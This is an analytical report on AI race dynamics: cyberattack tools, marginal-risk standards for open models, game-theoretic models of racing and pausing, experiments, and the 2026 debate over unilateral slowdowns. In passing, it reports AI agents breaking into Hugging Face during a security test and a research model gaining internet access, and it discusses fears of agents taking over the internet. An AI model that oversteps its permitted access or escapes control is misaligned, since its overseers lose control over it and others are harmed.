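Under the basic model's assumptions, defence can only deflect attacks to the other country, not prevent them. With equal defences, each country faces half of the attacks. If one country doubles its defence, its share falls to a third and the other's rises to two thirds, so the other has a reason to spend more as well. Both end up spending too much, and together they would do best to spend nothing. Governments also have a reason to hold back, because attacks deflected abroad may hit their own citizens and companies.

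The September 11 attacks led rich countries to spend heavily on security at home. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, used records of more than 12,500 attacks from 1968 to 2003 to check whether terrorism then moved elsewhere. They found no general shift from rich countries to poor ones, although attacks with American casualties became more concentrated in poor countries. The shift between regions was clearer. From the nine quarters before September 11 to the nine quarters after, the average number of incidents per quarter fell from 12.3 to 5.3 in the Americas and rose from 4.8 to 15 in the Middle East. Attacks on American targets in particular moved to the Middle East and Asia.

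Better security at home is only part of the explanation. Incidents in Africa fell from 9.4 per quarter to 2.4, which American airport checks can hardly explain. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also gave terrorists new grievances and put more foreigners within their reach.

### What attackers used in autumn 2026

AI gives cybercriminals a choice of tools that hijackers never had. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September 2026 software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. But on 24 November the UK government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

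The attackers were using programs that let an AI model search for weaknesses and break into systems with little supervision. Security teams originally built such programs to test their own defences. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs, combined with either "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can download and run it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests through an interface called an API. The illegal resellers sell access to these APIs without permission.

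The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but that their AI programs worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once. The programs could take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected interface that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. But it can only judge attacks that somebody noticed. It describes the AI programs as noisy and easy to detect, so its evidence probably leaves out quieter and more skilful attackers.

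The most popular of these programs, Artex, shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool. Its developer released it in the summer of 2026 for anyone to download, and it works with any large language model. According to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026), the developer took it down in October after criminals used it, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90 per cent of them first appeared after the developer removed the original. Some of the panels belong to security researchers, and the number might have grown even faster without the removal, but the removal came too late to stop the program from spreading.

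The FBI warned that people with minimal technical skill could use Artex for complex attacks on several targets at once, whereas the NCSC stressed that such programs gave a typical attacker no new capability. Both can be right, because Artex may use only techniques that practised criminals already knew but beginners did not.

### Judging a model by the risk it adds

If criminals can download a capable open model, it is unclear what a developer gains by restricting a closed one, or how much harm another open model would do. Many researchers and officials answer both questions by looking at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that from tools people already have, including other models, search engines and textbooks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a version of this test for open models in 2024. The US Commerce Department used the same idea in a report that year,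 and recommended monitoring open models but not yet restricting them.

OpenAI applied the standard before it released its gpt-oss open models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing models. They found that it added little to what other open models could already do, which contributed to the decision to release it.

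The standard prevents the common mistake of blaming a model for information anyone could find in a library. Its weakness is that each release adds to what the next one is compared against. If ten developers, one after another, release models that each add 1 point of risk to what is already available, no single release looks alarming, but together they add 10 points. Each developer can truthfully say that its restraint would have made little difference.

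The standard can also loosen the safeguards on closed models. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The competitor's release then affects the safety of two models. Added risk is a sensible measure when one company is deciding about one model and has no influence over the others. A government writing a rule for all ten developers should count all 10 points, because the rule would change what is available as well as what each release adds.

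The answer also depends on whose alternatives the analyst considers. The practised criminal who already knew every technique in Artex mostly gained speed from it, while the beginner gained the ability to attack at all, so an average of their gains would not accurately describe either of them.

### Delay, cost and detection

People who are blocked from misusing a closed model may have to wait for an open model that is as capable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If a closed model becomes good at finding software flaws and its developer keeps it from criminals, software makers have roughly that long to find and fix the flaws before an open model can find them too. Three months is enough to fix a widely used browser, but many hospitals and factories take much longer to update their equipment.

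Substitutes also take money and effort, which matters most for casual misusers. Buying access from an illegal reseller means paying a criminal who may take the money and disappear. Some attackers do so anyway, perhaps because they find closed models better than the free alternatives, in which case restrictions on closed models still deny them something. Buying access may also be cheaper than renting the computers to run an open model.

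Detection is the strongest reason to keep safeguards on closed models. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believes to be Chinese state-sponsored was using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and warned the organisations affected. It could see the group's requests because they passed through its own computers, as requests made through a reseller also do. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer would have seen the requests.

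A closed model that refuses every suspicious request creates a countervailing risk, because it may push determined attackers to open models, where nobody can watch them. Victims may still notice the attack, since current programs are noisy, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier.

Defences at the target work whichever AI model the attacker uses. If a hospital deletes a forgotten password, attackers can no longer get in with it, whether they use an open or a closed model. In Bier's model, the attacker has the resources for only one attack, and so would move on to another hospital. But when an AI program can easily search thousands of organisations, the attacker would probably have tried the second hospital anyway, so the first hospital's precautions add little to the second's danger.

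## What do models and experiments say rivals do when one side slows down?

The licensing rule in the opening example made the world safer if the rival reciprocated and more dangerous if it sped up. Either reaction could make sense. When one developer slows down, the others have a better chance of finishing first, so extra effort may seem more worthwhile. But a company that was rushing only because it feared losing can now spend longer on testing and still expect to win.

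Economists and political scientists use mathematical models of races to determine which effect is stronger. The models can show what the answer depends on, such as how much a rival fears losing or how quickly it would notice cheating, but they can't predict what a particular government or company will do. Modellers usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own.

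### The original AI race model

Later authors usually start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) summarises and extends it. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s. Safety work takes effort away from the race, so a team's performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance always wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

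Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the weaker one drops all its precautions because it can't bear to lose. Its performance is then 0.5, so the stronger team can win with safety set just below 0.3, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.7, the stronger one would have to cut its safety to just below 0.1, raising the chance of disaster to about 90 per cent. A leader that lets its rival catch up may therefore take more risks itself.

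Each team in this model chooses only once, so none can respond when a rival slows down. Later models allow such responses.

### When does a laggard cut corners?

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states over many periods. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. Both states learn over time, so the laggard may catch up, and a state that masters the technology can use it without risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e measures enmity and lies between 0 and 1. If e is 0.1, a state considers losing a tenth as bad as a disaster.

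The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to win even by taking risks. It cuts corners if it would hate to lose and its cruder technology still has a reasonable chance of success. Stafford and colleagues compare a laggard that cuts corners to a runner who is behind, but not hopelessly, and can win only by cheating.

When the model's other parameters fall within certain ranges, the outcome depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the cruder technology ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. If this product is no more than twice the risk of disaster from a cautious deployment, both states wait until the technology is safe. For example, if that risk is 1 per cent, the limit is 0.02, which is the product of an enmity of 0.1 and a 20 per cent chance of ending the race. Between this limit and a second, higher one, the race is more dangerous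 when the two states are level than when one is behind. Above the second limit, the laggard starts to gamble, and the race is more dangerous when one state is behind.

A leader that slows down and lets a bitter, capable rival catch up could make both safer, because the rival no longer needs to gamble. With a less hostile rival, slowing down could add a second state willing to deploy early. Stafford and colleagues study only the safest equilibrium in each case, so real states might act less safely. They also warn against treating the result as a reason to help one great power or hinder another, since reducing enmity may work better.

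Their model also shows how safer technology can increase the total risk. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard can hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader can too. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start taking a risk that they had previously avoided.

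### A race against a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total progress so far, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents what safety researchers and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than racing speed.

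There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, which tends to grow with the frontier's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability increases, with α larger than β.

A firm that races from the threshold moves away from it at speed 1 − g. A firm that develops at speed g stays on the threshold and takes no risk, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. They summarise the danger of racing as the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing as profitable as it is under the actual, changing rate. The firms' behaviour depends on how the effective hazard compares with two limits. The middle column of the table uses one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with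 α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower limit is what each firm gains when both race instead of pacing. Racing adds 1 − g more units of capability per unit of time, but each unit is worth only α − β to a firm because its rival's progress cancels part of the benefit. If the hazard is below this gain, both firms do better by racing, and any agreement to pace would collapse.

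The upper limit equals a firm's loss from slowing down while its rival races regardless. The firm loses the full α on every unit of capability it forgoes, because the rival does not slow down in return. Between the limits, each firm paces or races depending on which it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if both paced. The distance between the limits is (1 − g)β, so firms are more likely to get stuck in an unwanted race when a rival's progress does them more harm.

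Firms show more restraint when the danger is greater, because a disaster would end their own profits. They also show more restraint when safety progresses faster, because they then have less to gain from racing, and when they are patient, because patient firms care more about the dangers that come later in a race. If firms also cared about harm to the public, they would slow down at lower levels of danger.

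But danger is "low" here only relative to the profits from racing. In the racing-only region, firms stay above the threshold forever, so a disaster is eventually certain. The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard rate. If executives underestimate it, they may race when better-informed firms would slow down.

### What a firm gains by pausing alone

If two firms are level and one stops while the other races, the frontier moves as fast as before and the danger does not change. Only the leader can reduce the danger directly, and it has to give up some of its lead to do so.

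In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard is 0.9, between the two limits. The leader is on the safety threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, and starts to pace. If the rival also intends to pace once it has caught up, the leader's decision makes both firms permanently safe. If the rival intends to race whatever happens, the leader gets a short period of safety and loses its lead. Its expected payoff is then 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but a firm that cares solely about profit would still refuse to pace.

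A rival's self-interest gives a firm that pauses some protection. Once the rival is ahead, it sets the level of danger for both firms, and it has a reason to limit that danger because it would lose its own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate a maximum probability of disaster by any given date, for firms that start level with each other on the threshold and under some conditions on discounting and the speed of safety progress.

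A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because models above the threshold are still in use. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing even if its rival would cooperate, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth.

Each firm can also make its restraint depend on the other's. In one version of the model, both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. This works like a conditional pause, which ends if rivals do not join it. As long as the hazard rate never exceeds the upper limit, the threat to race is credible and keeps both firms pacing whenever they prefer pacing to racing.

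### What rivals know about each other

A threat to resume racing deters cheating only if rivals notice the cheating in time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore model firms that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of 1 − g times the length of the delay. With g at 0.5 and a delay of one year, the lead equals six months of full-speed work, and the firm keeps it even if the rival starts racing on the day it discovers the cheating.

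When the danger is moderate, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. Pacing fails at any delay when the danger is low, and can survive any delay when the danger is high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within AI companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their model, if the teams are hostile enough, the risk of disaster rises as they learn more about each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues trace this to the model's assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory, which gives teams that discover they are almost level a strong reason to drop their precautions. If luck also affects who wins, public information is often safer than secrecy, because teams that discover they are far apart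 compete less.

The two results concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and his colleagues ask what happens when teams learn how strong their rivals are before each makes its one decision. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether a firm can tell that its rival has broken an arrangement to go slowly. A monitoring scheme might provide both kinds, for example by confirming that a rival has paused while revealing that it is only a month behind. Stafford and colleagues add that when a rival is hopelessly behind, openness may give it enough knowledge to start gambling.

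### How much of the race is about the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories racing through a takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that labs racing at full speed take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on making AI more capable, and sets the value of a head start so that the labs in the model choose that share. Because the inputs are illustrative, the model can show how changing the incentives changes the outcome, but it is not evidence that the real risk is 75 per cent.

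Each lab picks a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Moving faster brings its profits forward and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize for leadership. A catastrophe anywhere would destroy every lab's business, but each lab considers only its own losses, so it counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds.

Gan then asks how much hazard a month's delay has to remove before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs, the answer is 0.25 per cent, which is the monthly cost of waiting for profits. If the labs choose separately but speed does not affect who wins the prize, the answer is three times as high, 0.75 per cent, because each counts only a third of the benefit. With the prize at stake, it is

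Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Racing labs therefore reject delays that would be well worth it for the industry as a whole.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
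|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximises the labs' joint profits, so it leaves out losses to anyone else. All the cases in the table assume that labs spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety. If a common rule also raised that share to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 per cent. Without a limit on speed, the same increase in safety work would reduce the chance only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because labs would respond by racing harder. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted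 safety audits but no speed limit, will not slow the race.

The prize looks like the main cause of the race, but its share of the effect depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize's link to speed first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard its own research adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The prize's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Both causes matter because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

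### One lab's restraint

Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping AI development without a promise that rivals will do the same. Gan tests it by holding one of the three labs at the common rule's research share, 0.06 per cent, and letting the other two respond. They cut their research shares only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint by one lab achieves about the same proportion of what all three would achieve together. If one lab cuts its research share to 10 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do.

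In Gan's model, total hazard is the average of the hazard each of the three labs produces, so the direct effect can be separated from the reaction. If the other two labs had not responded, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen by about 14 percentage points, to about 61 per cent. This is the direct effect. The other labs' reaction lowered the chance by about 4 points more.

Rivals could also react by speeding up. Gan shows that when the labs start level and one slows slightly, the others slow too if

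prize ÷ value of a lab without the prize > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. When one lab drops back, each remaining lab has more to lose in a catastrophe, because it is now more likely to win. That encourages caution. But with three or more labs, its chance of winning also moves closer to 50 per cent, where a small lead makes the most difference, and that encourages speed. With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the rest of the business, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's main example has a ratio of exactly 3, so a slight slowdown by one lab produces no reaction, although a large one does make the others slow.

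This suggests that restraint is more likely to backfire in a crowded industry than in a contest between two labs. However, the formula depends on Gan's particular model of the contest and on each lab choosing one research share for the whole race.

### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the race would slow as much as it would under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so working faster would not help any lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so the lab would bear the full hazard that its work added. The required benefit from a month's delay would fall from 8.25 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

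Gan points out that real publication falls short of this, because a lab that publishes late still gets a head start, a lab can keep some of its research private, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement can read the findings too. The model also assumes that labs that pool their findings progress no faster than a single lab would with the same research share. In practice, pooling could speed them all up by reducing duplicate work. The model covers only catastrophes caused by accidents or loss of control, so it leaves out misusers, who would also benefit from published findings. Gan's result is a good reason to think that a shared frontier weakens the incentive to race, but these limitations make it a poor basis for a publication policy.

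### Two countries and one winner

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simpler model. Two countries each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop artificial general intelligence at a normal or an accelerated pace. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In the model, exactly one country gets it first. If either accelerates, both lose a fixed amount, c, because of the added danger.

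Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. If both countries go at the normal pace, each has an even chance of coming first and an expected payoff of 60. If one accelerates alone, its chance rises to 75 per cent and its expected payoff is 80 − c, where c is what it loses by accelerating. When c is below 20, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is above 20, neither country has a reason to accelerate if both are going at the normal pace.

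Racing is always an equilibrium in this model, however large the danger. Once one country accelerates, both lose c, so the other raises its payoff from 40 − c to 60 − c by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. With the numbers above, the second country would hold back if its own acceleration increased c by more than 20.

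The RAND report, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan reach different conclusions about unilateral restraint partly because they add up danger differently. In the RAND model, one country's restraint does nothing for safety while the other accelerates. In Fudenberg and Koh's, restraint helps directly only if the country or firm that slows is in the lead. In Gan's, each lab produces a third of the hazard and can remove most of that third by itself. Which model is closest to reality depends on the danger. If the worst accidents come only from the world's most advanced AI system, a pause by the company in second place has little direct effect, but if any of several systems could cause one, every company that stops reduces the risk.

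Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in each round until the technology arrives. Cooperation is then easier if the technology is unlikely to arrive in any one round and countries do better at the normal pace until it does. Each country still needs a way to check what the other is doing.

### People playing the race

These models assume that everyone calculates correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead recruited people online and matched them in pairs to race, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

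The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or half in a tie, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who always chose Unsafe had only a 10 per cent chance of keeping the points.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people who generally like risk would choose Unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

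The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 80 per cent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without the control). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with a larger lead.

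Both patterns are mildly encouraging for someone considering a slowdown. A player who switches to Safe gives the opponent a Safe move to copy and a better position in the race, and both were associated with more caution. But the player who slows down falls behind, and may then be tempted to stop playing Safe.

These patterns do not prove cause and effect, because each choice also depended on everything earlier in the race. The experiment also left out the shared danger central to the race models. A setback hurt only the player who had it, so nobody had a reason to fear an opponent's recklessness or to slow down in the hope of making the opponent safer. Participants also played for small sums over about nine rounds, without advisers, voters or shareholders. The results are stronger evidence that people respond to a rival's last move than that governments would respond the same way.

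### Language models playing the race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of any one model.

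The opponent's last move best predicted the next choice for people and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, while the distance between the players best predicted it for GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 per cent of the time, whatever its position.

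Instructions had a much larger effect. In the models Pham and colleagues used to test this, describing the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because the researchers ran their detailed comprehension test on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules but only 22 per cent of those about how a move changed the state of the race.

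Language models can play thousands of races for little money, so an analyst might use them to stand in for a foreign government or a competing company. On this evidence, the predicted reaction would depend heavily on which model the analyst chose and how the prompt described the rival.

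## Should a company or country stop alone?

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, and the head of its rival Anthropic called on the whole industry to slow down. Neither had a promise that competitors would do the same. By November, people who worry about AI were arguing in public about whether a careful company or country should stop by itself. Many on both sides would welcome a worldwide pause. They disagree mainly about what everyone else would do if one developer stopped first.

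### From the July statement to the White House Accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun people's ability to control the results. They did not ask any company to slow down alone, because they thought competition put every company and country under intense pressure not to.

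In the same month, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. On 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A day later, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies seemed to be "sort of paused" without any formal agreement. He compared this to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Race officials can punish a driver who overtakes anyway, but nobody had that power over AI companies. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed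 a standards body to test them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his call to slow down on the weekend of 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had started to help build its successors, so progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a large group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research.

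Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first was the only step that Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Amodei also said that pacing development did not mean halting it.

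Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf was less impressed, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might help a leader stay ahead, so competitors have reason to distrust the proposal even if Amodei is sincere. Connor Martin (2026) also thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations.

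On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November. The pause did not cover products, and on 29 September OpenAI presented many new ones at its developer conference, including a personal assistant.

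The same day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia met Donald Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of protection: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, Free Press Journal, 2026). None of them limits how fast companies develop AI. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Trump promised that day not to "stifle" the technology.

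The US government was more willing to talk to China about AI accidents than about the pace of development. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's plan was harder for Beijing to accept. He said coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead, and he wanted to keep the export controls on chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as an attempt at containment, with the US asking everyone to slow down while it was ahead.

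### Did Google speed up because OpenAI stopped?

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, a report by the testing company Artificial Analysis. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October, when only selected users could try it. These releases may suggest that Google took advantage of OpenAI's caution, but they don't establish it.

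The dates make this doubtful. Counting back seven weeks from 18 November gives 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Developers usually spend months training and testing a large model, so Google had probably started work on the first of the four before OpenAI's September pause, and perhaps before the August one. Decrypt reported in October that Google credited the unusually high score of another model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. Google must have planned much of that well in advance.

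A run of releases is also a poor measure of how fast a company is doing research, because the company can publish several models from one long project or hold back a finished model until a better time. A pause of eleven days gave competitors very little opportunity to gain ground, since they would have had to learn of it, change their plans and finish the extra work before OpenAI started again.

The more encouraging story has the same weakness. Just over two weeks after Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, six companies signed an Accord that asked for them. He may have persuaded them, but Hassabis had also proposed independent testing in July, and the attack on Hugging Face had given every company a reason to want better checks. Companies worried by the same event may all become more careful without reacting to each other.

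Better evidence would be a decision that a competitor changed after hearing about the pause, such as cancelling a safety test, moving a launch date forward or setting a new budget for chips. The collapse of Moonshot's Indonesian chip deal within days of the US announcement is evidence of that kind. No similar evidence links Google's releases to OpenAI's pauses, so the record of autumn 2026 doesn't show whether rivals race ahead or follow when a company pauses.

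### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

The argument about unilateral restraint intensified around the start of November, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA as a position with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Under SURA, companies that take the dangers seriously must stop, regardless of what their competitors do. Their employees, including those who work on safety, should resign, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI development even if it expects others to continue.

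Alexander does not want a race. In a later reply to a critic, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he writes that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the companies most concerned about safety. But he thinks a pause by everyone probably won't happen, and that people should avoid ruining their chances in a world without it.

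In the fallback, which Alexander calls Plan C, the safety-minded companies stay ahead of the others until AI is about to become extremely dangerous. They then pause together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before a less careful competitor catches up. If they stopped now, they would lose the lead that the later pause depends on.

Suppose a careful company would reach a dangerous level of AI in 12 months, and its nearest competitor, which is less careful, would reach it in 18. The careful company can race to that level and then spend its six-month lead on safety work. If it stops for good today, the world has six more months to prepare before anyone reaches that level, but the less careful company gets there first, and the world loses six months of safety work by the company best placed to do it.

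Stopping gains more time if the leader has been speeding up its competitor. The leader's published methods may save the competitor time, or its success may attract investors to the whole industry. If the competitor would need 24 months without that help, stopping gives the world 12 more months instead of six. Amodei, who runs the sort of company that Alexander wants to keep in the lead, accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field.

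Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander but is more specific. He argues that careful companies can pay for monitoring and delays only while they have a lead and some power over prices. If they paused, he predicts, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This resembles the early race models, in which closely matched teams drop their precautions. In Gan's model, however, a large slowdown by one lab makes the other two slow down as well. Decker argues from incentives and gives no example of a pause having this effect. Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, sponsored his post, though he says this did not influence his views.

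Alexander and Decker have good reason to say that a competitor gains time if the leader stops, but it is much less certain that the competitor will use that time to go faster. It might be short of chips or money and already working as fast as it can, or it might see less need to hurry now that nobody is about to beat it.

### Stopping on condition that others follow

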